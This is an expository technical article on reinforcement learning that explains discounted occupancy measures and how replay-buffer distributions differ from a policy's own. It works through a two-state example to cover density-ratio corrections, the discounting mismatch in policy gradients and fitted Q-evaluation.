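# Occupancy measures and replay buffers: how stored experience differs from a policy's own state-action distribution, and what the difference does to learning

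## What an occupancy measure is

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards. The program chooses actions using a rule called a policy, and different policies lead it into different situations. For example, a cleaning robot that stays near the walls rarely crosses the middle of the room. A policy's occupancy measure gives how often each combination of situation and action occurs when the program follows that policy.

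Many learning programs keep a replay buffer, a store of past experience that they keep learning from. The policy changes during training, but the buffer still holds experience from older policies, so the frequencies of state-action pairs in the buffer generally differ from those under the current policy. Measuring this difference requires defining the current policy's frequencies exactly.

### Decision processes, values and stored experience

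The usual setting is the Markov decision process, a model operations researchers developed in the 1950s. It consists of states s, actions a, a reward r(s,a), a starting distribution μ₀ over states, and transition probabilities P(s′|s,a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state.

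Later rewards usually count for less. The reward at step t is multiplied by γ^t, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, and the return of a run is the sum of these discounted rewards. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 0.35 of an immediate one. The weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1−γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.9, so a reward of 1 at every step forever gives a return of 10.

The Q-value Q^π(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following π from then on. Q-values obey the Bellman equation, which in the words of the survey *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2023) connects "two adjacent steps":

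Q^π(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ_{s′} P(s′|s,a) Σ_{a′} π(a′|s′) Q^π(s′,a′)

For an optimal policy, the average over next actions a′ becomes a maximum, which gives the Bellman optimality equation. The true Q-values on the right-hand side are rarely known, so learning algorithms use their current estimates instead and train the left-hand side towards the result, a method called bootstrapping.

A replay buffer holds transitions, each made up of a state, an action, the reward and the next state. Neural networks need a lot of data, and *Accounting for the Sequential Nature of States to Learn Features* (2022) describes the buffer as a way to get more out of each interaction, since the program can reuse old experience while it continues to act. The policy that collected a transition is the behaviour policy, and the policy being evaluated or improved is the target policy. Nachum and Dai (2020), in *Reinforcement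 Learning via Fenchel-Rockafellar Duality*, distinguish off-policy from offline learning. An off-policy method learns from other policies' data but can usually collect more of its own, whereas an offline method has only a fixed dataset.

### The discounted occupancy

Nachum and Dai define the occupancy measure of a policy as

d^π(s,a) = (1−γ) Σ_{t≥0} γ^t P(s_t = s, a_t = a)

where P(s_t = s, a_t = a) is the probability that the policy, begun from μ₀, is in state s and takes action a at step t. The factor 1−γ makes the weights sum to one, so d^π is an ordinary probability distribution over state-action pairs. The weights (1−γ)γ^t are those of a geometric distribution over time, as Milosevic and Scherf (2025) note in *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning*, and this gives a concrete way to picture d^π. Run the policy. At each step, stop with probability 1−γ and write down the current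 pair; otherwise carry on. Then d^π(s,a) is the chance of writing down (s,a).

Some authors leave out the factor 1−γ. Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022), in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*, and Liu and Li (2026), in *Linear Occupancy Homomorphisms for Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, define occupancy as the expected discounted number of visits, so the total is 1/(1−γ) instead of 1. This changes only the scale, by a factor of ten at γ = 0.9. Summing d^π(s,a) over actions gives the state occupancy d^π(s).

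An environment with two states, A and B, illustrates all of this. In A, the only action is "go", which leads to B with reward 0. In B, there are two actions: "stay" leads to B again with reward 0, and "back" leads to A with reward 1. The discount factor is 0.9, and every run starts in A.

A policy that always stays in B is in A at step 0 and in B from step 1 on. Step 0 has weight 0.1, so (A,go) has occupancy 0.1 and (B,stay) has the remaining 0.9. A policy that always goes back is in A on even steps and in B on odd ones. Its occupancy of (A,go) is 0.1 × (1 + 0.81 + 0.6561 + …) = 0.1/0.19 = 0.526, and its occupancy of (B,back) is 0.9 times that, or 0.474. The table also includes a policy that chooses between stay and back with equal probability in B.

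| Pair | Reward | Always "stay" | Fair coin in B | Always "back" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (A,go) | 0 | 0.100 | 0.379 | 0.526 |
| (B,stay) | 0 | 0.900 | 0.310 | 0 |
| (B,back) | 1 | 0 | 0.310 | 0.474 |
| Return | | 0 | 3.10 | 4.74 |

### Frequency in equals frequency out

Occupancies cannot be arbitrary numbers. A policy can act in a state only as often as it arrives there, and the definition turns this into an equation. Milosevic and Scherf derive it by separating step 0 from the rest. Step 0 contributes (1−γ)μ₀(s) to the occupancy of state s. For any later step, the chance of being in s is the sum, over all pairs (s′,a′), of the chance of being at that pair one step earlier times P(s|s′,a′). Put this into the definition, shift the time index back by one, and a factor γ comes out in front of a sum that is again the occupancy:

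Σ_a d^π(s,a) = (1−γ) μ₀(s) + γ Σ_{s′,a′} P(s|s′,a′) d^π(s′,a′)

The left side is how often the policy leaves s by any action. The right side is how often it enters s, either because a run starts there or because an earlier step leads there. Papers often call these equations Bellman flow constraints, as *Optimistic Planning by Regularized Dynamic Programming* (2023) does.

For the policy that always goes back, the inflow to A is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.474 = 0.526 and the inflow to B is 0.9 × 0.526 = 0.474, both matching the table. For the policy that always stays, the inflow to B is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.9.

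The policy does not appear in the flow equation, so many occupancies satisfy it. Fixing a policy π requires each state's inflow to divide among the actions in the proportions π(a|s). This gives one equation per state-action pair, and Nachum and Dai point out that these equations determine d^π uniquely. A computer can solve them exactly in an environment with a few hundred states and known transition probabilities.

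### The long-run share of time

When γ = 1, the starting term in the flow equation vanishes, and the equation becomes the condition for a stationary distribution, which is that one step of the policy leaves the distribution over states unchanged. If only one such distribution exists, it gives the long-run, undiscounted share of time that the policy spends in each state. Multiplying this by π(a|s) gives the share for each state-action pair.

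*Steady State Analysis of Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, 2020) sets out the standard conditions. If the policy can get from every state to every other, and the average time to return to a state is finite, then there is exactly one stationary distribution, and each state's share is one divided by its average return time. The policy that always goes back returns to A every two steps, so A's share is one half. The probabilities at a single step t need not converge, even under these conditions. Under this policy, the probability of being in A alternates between 1 and 0 forever, and only the average over time converges. An environment with two inescapable traps has several stationary distributions, and the long-run share of each state depends on where the run began.

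Tasks that end, such as games, can also have a long-run distribution. Huang treats the learning process as an endless loop of episodes, each beginning when the last one finishes, and proves that it has a unique stationary distribution under every policy, provided that episodes have finite average length.

The discounted and long-run frequencies differ because discounting gives more weight to the early steps of a run. The policy that always stays spends none of its long-run time in A, yet its discounted occupancy of A is 0.1. For the policy that always goes back, the long-run frequency of A is 0.5 and the discounted occupancy is 0.526. The difference disappears if runs start from the stationary distribution, since every step then has the same distribution and reweighting the steps changes nothing; *On the Convergence Rates of Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) uses this fact for the optimal policy.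 The expected return is then the average reward per step times 1/(1−γ), a relation that *Infinite-Horizon Policy-Gradient Estimation* (2011) also gives. Always going back earns 0.5 per step on average, so its expected return is 0.5 × 10 = 5, midway between the returns from A (4.74) and B (5.26).

The two also approach each other as γ rises to 1. In the example, the discounted occupancy of A under "back" is 1/(1+γ), which is 0.526 at γ = 0.9, 0.503 at 0.99 and 0.5003 at 0.999. Under "stay" it is 1−γ, which falls from 0.1 to 0.01 to 0.001. In both cases the gap shrinks roughly in proportion to 1−γ. *Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proves a bound of this kind for finite environments in general, both for tasks that end and for tasks that never end, assuming in the second case that every policy's chain mixes properly.

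How close γ must be to 1 for the occupancy measure to approximate the policy's long-run behaviour depends on how quickly the state distribution settles. Mambelli, Bongers and colleagues (2024), in *When Do Off-Policy and On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Align?*, explain the limit by splitting the run at the time T when the state distribution has stopped changing. The steps before T carry a total weight of 1−γ^T, which goes to zero as γ goes to 1. If settling takes 100 steps, that weight is 63 per cent at γ = 0.99 and still about 10 per cent at γ = 0.999, so even with a discount factor of 0.99 the occupancy measure can mostly describe the opening phase. Their argument is slightly oversimplified, because most chains approach their final distribution without ever reaching it, and the limit they state, that of the distribution at step t, does not exist for a policy that alternates as "back"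 does. The limit of the time-averaged distribution avoids both problems.

The distinction also matters for data that come straight from the current policy. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used training method, runs the current policy, records the steps and samples uniformly from the record, so a late step is as likely to be drawn as an early one. Wang and colleagues observe that these samples follow the undiscounted distribution, although the formula for the gradient of the discounted return requires the discounted one. Weighting each sample by γ^t would correct this, but training would then nearly ignore everything that happens late in a run.

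### Return as an average over the occupancy

The expected return J(π) is a sum over time of discounted expected rewards. Writing out each expectation gives

J(π) = Σ_t γ^t Σ_{s,a} P(s_t = s, a_t = a) r(s,a)

With bounded rewards and γ below 1 the order of the two sums does not matter. Summing over time first collects, for each pair, exactly the series in the definition of d^π, short of the factor 1−γ. Hence

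J(π) = 1/(1−γ) × Σ_{s,a} d^π(s,a) r(s,a)

Return is the expected reward under the occupancy, divided by 1−γ. In the example, only (B,back) gives a reward, so always going back has a return of 0.474/0.1 = 4.74. The rewards arrive at steps 1, 3, 5 and so on, and adding up the discounted rewards directly gives the same result, 0.9 + 0.729 + 0.590 + … = 0.9/0.19 = 4.74.

Milosevic and Scherf prove the identity for any bounded function of state and action, not just rewards. The same average can therefore count visits to a dangerous state or measure how wrong a value estimate is at the states and actions the policy visits.

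Q-values also give the return, because it equals the average Q-value at the start of a run. Under "back", the Bellman equation gives Q(A,go) = 4.74, Q(B,back) = 1 + 0.9 × 4.74 = 5.26 and Q(B,stay) = 0.9 × 5.26 = 4.74. The policy picks the action with the higher Q-value in B, so it satisfies the optimality equation, and 4.74 is the best return available from A. Under "stay", the values are 0 for (A,go), 0 for (B,stay) and 1 for (B,back).

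Each of these policies has a well-defined Q-value for an action it never takes. But its occupancy for that action is zero, so the data it collects will never include the action, no matter how long it runs.

### From occupancy back to policy

An occupancy determines its policy wherever the policy goes. The probability of an action in a state is the occupancy of the pair as a share of the state's total:

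π(a|s) = d^π(s,a) / Σ_{a′} d^π(s,a′)

For the coin-tossing policy this gives 0.310/(0.310 + 0.310) = 1/2, which matches the probability the policy assigns to each action. In a state with zero occupancy the formula gives 0/0, so the occupancy doesn't determine what the policy does there. This doesn't affect the return, because a run practically never reaches such a state.

Conversely, any set of non-negative numbers that satisfies the flow equation is the occupancy of the policy that the formula yields, and each policy has only one occupancy. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (2022) uses this correspondence to switch between policies and occupancies.

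A policy with memory also has an occupancy measure, which keeps the policy's discounted visit frequencies but not the order of events. Laroche and colleagues consider an environment with a single state, where one action loops and another ends the run, and a policy that loops exactly n times and then ends. This policy has to count its loops, so its action depends on more than the current state. For n = 2 and γ = 0.9, its discounted visits are 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 for looping and 0.81 for ending. A memoryless policy that loops with probability 1.9/2.71, about 0.70, has the same occupancy and therefore the same return. But every run of the counting policy lasts three steps, while a run of the memoryless policy can last any number of steps.

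### The best policy as a linear programme

Return is a weighted sum of occupancies, and the flow equation is linear in them. Finding the best policy therefore amounts to this problem: choose numbers d(s,a) so as to

maximise Σ_{s,a} d(s,a) r(s,a), subject to the flow equation in every state and d(s,a) ≥ 0.

That is a linear programme, a type of problem with reliable solution methods. The ratio above then converts the best d into a policy. *Efficient Global Planning in Large MDPs via Stochastic Primal-Dual Optimization* (2022) credits the formulation to Manne in 1960, with further work by d'Epenoux in 1963 and Denardo in 1970.

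The example has three unknown occupancies. Let z be the occupancy of (B,back). The flow equation for A gives (A,go) an occupancy of 0.1 + 0.9z, and the equation for B then gives (B,stay) an occupancy of 0.9 − 1.9z. Occupancies can't be negative, so z is at most 0.9/1.9, or about 0.474. The objective is z, so it is largest at this limit, where the occupancy of (B,stay) is zero and the policy always goes back from B.

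The permitted occupancies in this example form a line segment, with "stay" at one end and "back" at the other. In larger environments they form a convex polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces. A linear objective always has a maximum at one of the polytope's corners.

The return is not linear in the policy. If the policy goes back with probability p, its return is 9p/(1 + 0.9p), so at p = 0.5 the return is 3.10, well over half of the 4.74 at p = 1. In this example the return always increases with p, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) states that, in general, policy optimisation is nonconvex in the policy's parameters and linear in occupancy space. The change of variables does not make deep reinforcement learning easy, because a neural network's parameters still determine the occupancy through a highly nonconvex map, as Milosevic and Scherf stress. Training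 therefore has to proceed by small local steps.

Every linear programme has a companion problem called its dual. Here the dual has one unknown V(s) per state, and it minimises the average of V over starting states while keeping V(s) at least as large as r(s,a) + γ Σ_{s′} P(s′|s,a) V(s′) for every action. In the example the solution is V(A) = 4.74 and V(B) = 5.26, the best returns obtainable from each state. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* interprets these values as shadow prices, with V(s) being the value of one extra unit of inflow to state s. An algorithm can therefore work with either the occupancies in the original problem or the values in its dual.

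Writing the programme down, however, requires the transition probabilities and one variable for every state-action pair. A learning algorithm seldom has the probabilities, and there may be too many pairs to list. It has a record of transitions instead, and a plain average over that record weights each pair by how often it was stored, regardless of d^π.

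## How the contents of a replay buffer relate to the current policy's occupancy

Sampling from a replay buffer gives a distribution over state-action pairs, called the buffer distribution d^D. It depends on which policies filled the buffer, how many transitions each supplied, and how the program samples them.

### A mixture of occupancies

Suppose that policies π₁, …, π_N each ran one long episode from the starting distribution μ₀, and that the program weights a transition from step t by (1−γ)γ^t. Each episode then contributes, on average, the occupancy of the policy that produced it, so the expected contents of the buffer are the mean of these occupancies:

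d^D(s,a) = (1/N) Σ_i d^{π_i}(s,a)

In the environment with states A and B, let half the episodes follow "stay" and half follow "back". The buffer distribution is then 0.313 for (A,go), 0.45 for (B,stay) and 0.237 for (B,back). Neither policy has these frequencies, but a third policy does. The flow equation is linear, so the mean of several occupancies satisfies it too and is itself the occupancy of a memoryless policy, which the ratio formula recovers:

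π_D(a|s) = Σ_i d^{π_i}(s) π_i(a|s) / Σ_i d^{π_i}(s)

*Model Imitation for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) credits the one-to-one match between occupancies and memoryless policies to Syed and colleagues in 2008.

In the example, π_D goes back from B with probability 0.237/(0.45 + 0.237) = 0.345. Averaging the two policies' action probabilities would instead give 0.5, since half the episodes always go back and half never do. The formula gives a lower figure because it weights each policy's choice by the time that policy spends in the state, and "stay" has an occupancy of 0.9 in B against 0.474 for "back". Going back with probability 0.345 earns a return of 2.37, which is exactly midway between the two policies' returns of 0 and 4.74, as it should be, whereas going back with probability 0.5 earns 3.10.

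### One memoryless policy for the whole buffer

Laroche and colleagues prove more generally that for any policy with memory, some memoryless policy generates the same distribution of transitions. The ratio formula again gives this memoryless policy. The theorem covers ensembles and policies that a learner updates as it goes. It also covers picking a policy at random before each episode and keeping it to the end. This amounts to following a single policy with memory, because every later action depends on the initial pick.

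This generality matters because many programs change their policy in the middle of an episode. The new policy then starts from the state the old one reached, not from a state drawn from μ₀, so the buffer's distribution is not exactly an average of the occupancies d^{π_i}. It is still the occupancy of a single policy with memory, so the theorem applies.

The theorem requires the occupancy to be σ-finite. With countably many states and actions, this means that the expected number of visits to each state-action pair is finite. Discounting guarantees this because the discounted visits to all pairs total at most 1/(1−γ). Without discounting, the equivalence can fail. For example, in an environment with one state and two actions that both lead back to it, a policy can take the first action once and the second forever after. A memoryless policy either never takes the first action or takes it infinitely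 often, so none can match a count of exactly one.

Long-run frequencies require similar caution because they do not always exist. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (2026) defines them only for policies whose average over time converges. A program that alternates between "stay" and "back" in blocks of 10, 100, 1,000 steps and so on has no such average, and the contents of its buffer depend on when someone inspects it.

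The equivalence is much older than the 2022 proof. Laroche and Tachet Des Combes (2023), in *On the Occupancy Measure of Non-Markovian Policies in Continuous MDPs*, acknowledge that textbooks had reported it for countable spaces for decades. *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) cites a 1988 proof by Borkar, and *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs* (2018) gives a version for undiscounted tasks that end. Laroche and Tachet Des Combes present the extension to continuous states as new. For discounted problems, that claim seems too strong, because the 2018 paper on Borel spaces, which include continuous ones, lists proofs from 1997 onwards.

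As in the loop-counting example, the mixed buffer matches π_D on single transitions but not on whole trajectories. Every run in the buffer either always goes back or never does, so no run goes back at its first visit to B and stays at its second. Under π_D this happens with probability 0.345 × 0.655 = 0.226. Half the runs in the buffer have a return of 4.74 and half have a return of 0, while runs of π_D have the same mean return but mostly fall in between. A learning method that draws transitions one at a time can treat the whole buffer as if π_D had generated it, but a method that uses several consecutive steps from the same run cannot, because the order of actions then affects its training targets.

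### Windows, episode lengths and cut-off runs

Most replay buffers have a fixed capacity and overwrite their oldest transition when a new one arrives. *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay* (Fedus, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2020) describes such a buffer by its capacity and the age of its oldest policy, measured in network updates since that policy acted. Deep Q-Networks (DQN), a method that learned to play Atari games, keeps a million transitions and updates its network once every four steps. The oldest policy represented in the buffer is therefore 250,000 updates old, and the full buffer holds about four transitions from each of 250,000 successive policies. Four transitions are far too few to estimate any one policy's occupancy, but the full buffer has enough to estimate the average occupancy across these policies.

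If this buffer were ten times larger and the rate of updates stayed the same, its oldest policy would be 2.5 million updates old. The larger buffer usually contains a wider range of states and actions, but it also lags further behind the current policy. Fedus and colleagues treat age as only a loose proxy for how much old and current policies differ, because a program that cycles through a few policies may have old data that match its current behaviour exactly. Fan and Ramadge (2021), in *Explaining Off-Policy Actor-Critic From A Bias-Variance Perspective*, expect the mismatch between the current policy and the mixture to grow until the current policy begins to converge.

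A buffer that never discards anything also causes earlier transitions to be drawn more often in total. Suppose the program draws one transition uniformly after every step. The transition from step k has a 1/k chance of being drawn immediately, then 1/(k+1) after the next step, and so on, for a total of about ln(T/k) expected draws by step T. After a million steps, a transition from step 10,000 has had about 4.6 expected draws and one from step 500,000 about 0.7. Fan and Ramadge plot the same imbalance, which is one motive for methods that favour recent experience. In a full sliding window, the imbalance disappears over time because each transition stays for the same number of steps and has the same chance of being drawn at each step.

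Episode lengths also change the mixture. Programs commonly sample stored transitions uniformly, without the weight γ^t, so a policy's share of the mixture is its share of the transitions. If ten episodes of an old policy last 50 steps each and ten of a new one last 200, the new policy supplies 80 per cent of the data. This shifts the mixture towards good behaviour in a balancing task, where good policies last longer, and away from it in a maze, where good policies finish sooner. As long as the buffer contains complete episodes, a memoryless policy still reproduces the undiscounted visit counts, because visits to a state equal starts there plus arrivals from other steps.

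Cutting runs short can break this balance. Suppose the program runs "back" for three steps and stops. The record is go, back, go, with weights 1, 0.9 and 0.81, so (A,go) has a share of 1.81/2.71 = 0.668. No policy in this environment has an occupancy above 0.526 for that pair. The last "go" leads to B, but the record ends before the next action, so inflow and outflow no longer match.

The error from cutting a run off after L steps shrinks as L grows, because the missing part has a discounted weight of γ^L. At γ = 0.99, that is 37 per cent for 100 steps and 0.004 per cent for 1,000. The missing weight is larger for later steps in a run. Fan and Ramadge consider the discounted future from step i onwards, where the missing weight is γ^{L−i}. With the same γ, about 60 per cent of the discounted future is missing at step 950 of a 1,000-step run.

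### The density ratio

The density ratio compares the two distributions pair by pair:

w(s,a) = d^π(s,a) / d^D(s,a)

Weighting each stored sample by w turns averages over the buffer into averages under the target policy π, because d^D(s,a) w(s,a) = d^π(s,a). This works only if d^D is positive wherever d^π is positive. When the buffer contains only "stay" episodes and the target policy is "back", the ratio at (B,back) is 0.474/0, which is undefined, and reweighting the stored samples can't make up for the missing ones.

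If the target policy produced a share c of the mixture, d^D is at least c times d^π everywhere, so the ratio d^π/d^D can't exceed 1/c. In the buffer that is half "stay" and half "back", the ratio is at most 2 for either policy. For DQN's buffer, the same argument gives a limit of 250,000, which is too large to be useful. It gives no limit for a policy that has just changed, because that policy hasn't contributed any data yet.

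Dividing each distribution into a state part and an action part splits the ratio:

w(s,a) = [d^π(s) / d^D(s)] × [π(a|s) / π_D(a|s)]

The second factor needs only action probabilities, which a program can often store or calculate, but the first requires knowing how often each policy reaches the state. Suppose the data come from the policy that tosses a fair coin in B, and the program samples uniformly from a long run. Each of the three pairs then has a long-run frequency of one third. For the target "stay", with discounted occupancies of 0.1 and 0.9, the weights should be 0.1/0.333 = 0.3 on (A,go) and 0.9/0.333 = 2.7 on (B,stay).

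Weighting the data by action probabilities alone gives weights of 1 for state A and 2 for (B,stay). This removes (B,back) and doubles (B,stay) to compensate, but state A still makes up one third of the data when it should make up one tenth. The weights must also be multiplied by a state factor, which is 0.3 for A and 0.9/0.667 = 1.35 for B. This gives (B,stay) the correct weight of 1.35 × 2 = 2.7.

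The correct weights also depend on which steps the program discounts. For the same coin-tossing data and the same target, the possibilities are:

| Data | Occupancy of "stay" | Weight on (A,go) | Weight on (B,stay) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run | Discounted | 0.30 | 2.70 |
| Discounted | Discounted | 0.26 | 2.90 |
| Long-run | Long-run | 0 | 3.00 |

A ratio calculated for one row is wrong for the others. *Off-Policy Policy Gradient with State Distribution Correction* (2019) describes one version of its algorithm that learns a discounted ratio but computes the gradient from undiscounted samples. The paper's preferred version applies discounting to both.

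Siboni (2026), in *Free Everywhere, Exact on Trees*, writes the same split for each time step t and points out that PPO and its predecessor TRPO keep the action factor but set the state factor to 1. This is exact only if the old and new policies visit each state equally often, and the error grows as the policies diverge. These methods therefore restrict how far a policy may move before they collect new data.

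The state factor depends on action probabilities, since policies reach different states only by acting differently earlier. According to Siboni, the state factor at step t is the average, over the stored histories that end in that state, of the product of all earlier action ratios. A coin-tossing run can be in B at step 3 either because it stayed twice, with probability 0.25, or because it went back and returned, with probability 0.5. For the target policy "stay", the product is 2 × 2 = 4 for the first history and 0 for the second, so the average is (0.25 × 4 + 0.5 × 0)/0.75 = 1.33. This is the correct factor, because "stay" is certain to be in B at step 3 and the coin-tossing policy is there with probability 0.75.

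Each run, though, gives a weight of either 4 or 0, never 1.33. Siboni shows that the variance of such products grows exponentially with the number of steps, so a good deal of research has gone into estimating the ratio in other ways.

### Sampling without discounting

The ratio of 0.3 at (A,go) combines two mismatches, one between policies and one between discounted and undiscounted frequencies. The second remains even when the current policy filled the buffer, as when PPO samples uniformly. Authors sometimes overlook this second mismatch. *Cochain Perspectives on Temporal-Difference Signals for Learning Beyond Markov Dynamics* (2026) defines a discounted occupancy and then equates averages under it with samples from a replay buffer that the same policy filled. The equality holds only if the sampling applies the discount weights.

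The consequences are clearest for policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy's parameters in the direction that raises the return fastest. The exact direction is

∇J = 1/(1−γ) × Σ_{s,a} d^π(s,a) Q^π(s,a) ∇ log π(a|s)

with discounting in two places, inside Q^π and in the occupancy d^π. Most implementations keep the first and drop the second. One defence is that the real aim is often the undiscounted return. *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2020) takes this view, under which the outer weight γ^t does not belong in the formula and the discounted Q-values are the approximation.

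Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, prove that the resulting update need not be the gradient of any function. Their example has two states. One action in the first state leads to the second, one action in the second earns a reward of 1, and any other action ends the episode. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities of the useful actions, each with its own parameter, and p₁′ and p₂′ their derivatives. The update is γp₁′p₂ for the first parameter and p₁p₂′ for the second. If these were the partial derivatives of one function, differentiating the first with respect to the second parameter and the second with respect to the first parameter would give the same result. The results are γp₁′p₂′ and p₁′p₂′, which are equal only when γ = 1. Both updates are still positive, so training improves the policy in this example.

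In their other example, one parameter sets the probability p of action 1 in every state. Over three steps, always choosing action 1 earns +1, −2 and +100, and always choosing action 2 earns −1, +2 and −100. With γ = 0, the correct update counts only the first step and increases p by an amount proportional to 2p(1−p). Without the outer weight, the second step adds −4p(1−p) and reverses the direction. The reward of 100 has no influence, because it depends on the second action and Q-values at γ = 0 ignore later rewards. Training therefore converges towards always choosing action 2, which is the worst policy by both discounted and undiscounted return. Nota and Thomas chose γ = 0 for simplicity and state that similar cases exist at γ = 0.99 in long tasks.

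All eight popular algorithms that they reviewed leave out the outer weight, and only one of the eight original papers mentioned it.

Wang and colleagues prove that, despite the same omission, the policy's return converges to the optimum for any constant step size if each state has its own parameters and fresh data is sampled uniformly. It converges because every state keeps receiving some weight, so its action probabilities keep improving whatever the exact proportions. The theorem does not cover Nota and Thomas's bad example because the states there share a parameter, as states do in any neural network. The theorem also assumes that every state can be a starting state and that either all policies eventually finish or all of them keep visiting every state. The A/B environment meets neither condition, since runs never start in B and "stay" never returns to A.

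For the standard softmax policy with one best action per state, Wang and colleagues also calculate the effect on speed. After many updates with equal step sizes, the remaining error of uncorrected training, divided by that of corrected training, approaches

(1/|S|) Σ_s d^{π*}(s) / d̄^{π*}(s)

where π* is the optimal policy, d̄^{π*}(s) its undiscounted share of time in state s, and |S| the number of states. Take two states with undiscounted shares of 0.8 and 0.2. If the discounted shares are equal, the result is (0.625 + 2.5)/2 = 1.56, so leaving out the correction makes the final error 56 per cent larger. If they are 0.9 and 0.1, the result is 0.81 and the uncorrected method is the faster one. What slows it down is a state that matters early in a run but takes up little of the total time.

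The guarantees are weaker with shared parameters. Wang and colleagues bound the difference between the two state distributions, summed over states, by 2m(1−γ)/(1−α), where α is the largest chance, over all policies and starting points, that an episode is still running after m steps. If every policy has at least an even chance of finishing within 100 steps, the bound is 0.4 at γ = 0.999 but 4 at γ = 0.99, which is uninformative because the difference can never exceed 2. They also show that, for a smooth objective, uncorrected training repeatedly reaches points where the squared length of the true gradient is at most of order (1−γ)², though a small gradient doesn't guarantee a good policy.

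In their tests with small neural networks on three tasks, uncorrected training sometimes learned faster at low discount factors (γ). On one task, in which an agent walks along a cliff, the corrected version improved faster at first in some settings. The two became more alike as γ approached 1.

These results all concern data from the current policy, and Nota and Thomas explicitly exclude replay-buffer updates from their results. Raising γ does not remove the mismatch that old policies cause. In the buffer that is half "stay" and half "back", the discounted share of state A is 0.313 at γ = 0.9, compared with 0.526 under the current policy, "back". As γ approaches 1, the two shares approach 0.25 and 0.5, so the gap widens from 0.21 to 0.25.

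## How the stored distribution changes the fitted values

Fitted Q-evaluation estimates the Q-values of a fixed target policy from stored transitions. In each round it computes the bootstrapped target r + γ Σ π(a′|s′) Q(s′,a′) for every transition and fits new Q-values to these targets by least squares. Fitted Q-iteration does the same for the best policy, using a maximum over next actions instead of the average. The buffer distribution d^D affects the result through the least-squares fit, because a state-action pair with more stored transitions contributes more to the total squared error.

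### A separate value for every pair

If the program keeps a table with a separate number for each state-action pair, the best number for a pair is the average of its own targets, regardless of how much data the buffer holds on other pairs. If the buffer contains every pair, each round applies the Bellman equation exactly, apart from sampling noise, and the largest error over all pairs falls to at most γ times its previous size. Any such buffer distribution therefore leads to the same solution.

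The distribution still affects noise and speed. The average of n targets has a standard error proportional to 1/√n, so a pair with a hundredth of another's data has ten times its standard error if the targets are equally noisy. The effect on speed applies to methods that update on one drawn transition at a time. If each update moves a value a tenth of the way to its target, removing 90 per cent of the error takes about 22 updates. A pair that makes up a third of the buffer gets these in about 66 draws, while one that makes up a thousandth needs about 22,000. Q-learning with a table finds the optimal policy under the usual conditions that it visits every pair infinitely often and its step size shrinks at a suitable rate (Santos, Carvalho and colleagues, 2021, *The Impact of Data Distribution on Q-learning with Function Approximation*).

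A state-action pair missing from the buffer keeps its starting value. If only "stay" has filled the buffer, (B,back) never occurs. Evaluating "stay" still works, because no target uses the missing value, but evaluating "back" gives (A,go) 0.9 times the starting value of (B,back). Fitted Q-iteration also depends on that starting value, so its preference between "stay" and "back" has no support in the data. If (B,back) starts at 10, the other two values settle at 9 and the program prefers "back". If (B,back) starts at −10 and the others start at 0, they remain at 0 and the program prefers "stay".

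### When pairs share parameters

Most environments have too many pairs for a table, so programs use a model with fewer parameters than pairs. For the A/B environment, let the model be

Q(A,go) = w, Q(B,stay) = 2w, Q(B,back) = u

This model can't change the value of (A,go) without changing that of (B,stay) by twice as much. When the targets don't fit this pattern, the regression has to compromise, and the buffer distribution determines which errors count most. The regression is a projection: it replaces the target function by the closest function in the model's class, where the distance between two functions is the length of their difference f in the norm

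‖f‖_D = √( Σ_{s,a} d^D(s,a) f(s,a)² )

A function class is realizable if it contains the true Q-values. It is Bellman complete if the Bellman operator, which turns a set of Q-values into the next round's targets, maps every function in the class to a function in the class. Under completeness, the class can always fit the targets exactly, so the projection changes nothing and the model behaves like a table. Realizability alone guarantees an exact fit only when the current Q-values are already correct.

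The model above is realizable for the target policy "stay", whose true values are 0, 0 and 1, since w = 0 and u = 1 give these values. It isn't Bellman complete, because with w = 1 the targets for (A,go) and (B,stay) are both 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and the model can't give the two pairs equal non-zero values. A smaller model that fixes w at 0 would be complete for "stay", so adding a parameter can destroy completeness. Van der Laan and Kallus (2025), in *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting*, give this as the reason completeness is an awkward assumption. A larger class usually approximates the true values better, but to be complete it must also contain the targets that its new functions generate.

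Without completeness, convergence depends on how the Bellman step and the projection combine. An operator is a contraction in a norm if it shrinks the distance between any two functions by at least a fixed factor below 1, so repeating it leads to a single fixed point. A policy's Bellman operator is a contraction with factor γ both in the norm that takes the largest error and in the norm that weights squared errors by the policy's stationary distribution. Least-squares projection onto a linear class never increases distances in the norm defined by the data. If the data follow a different distribution from the policy's stationary one, these guarantees hold in different norms, and the combined step may not contract in any of them.

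Suppose the target policy is "stay" and a round of fitting starts with w at 1 instead of the correct 0, so the errors are 1 at (A,go) and 2 at (B,stay). The Bellman step gives both targets an error of 1.8. With equal data on the two pairs, the fit raises w to (1.8 + 2 × 1.8)/(1 + 4) = 1.08, for errors of 1.08 and 2.16. With the weights 0.1 and 0.9 from the occupancy of "stay", it lowers w to 0.924. The pair (B,back) has its own parameter, so it doesn't affect w.

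| How to measure the error | At the start | After the Bellman step | After the fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest error, equal data | 2 | 1.8 | 2.16 |
| Mean squared error, equal data | 2.5 | 3.24 | 2.92 |
| Mean squared error, occupancy of "stay" | 3.7 | 3.24 | 3.16 |

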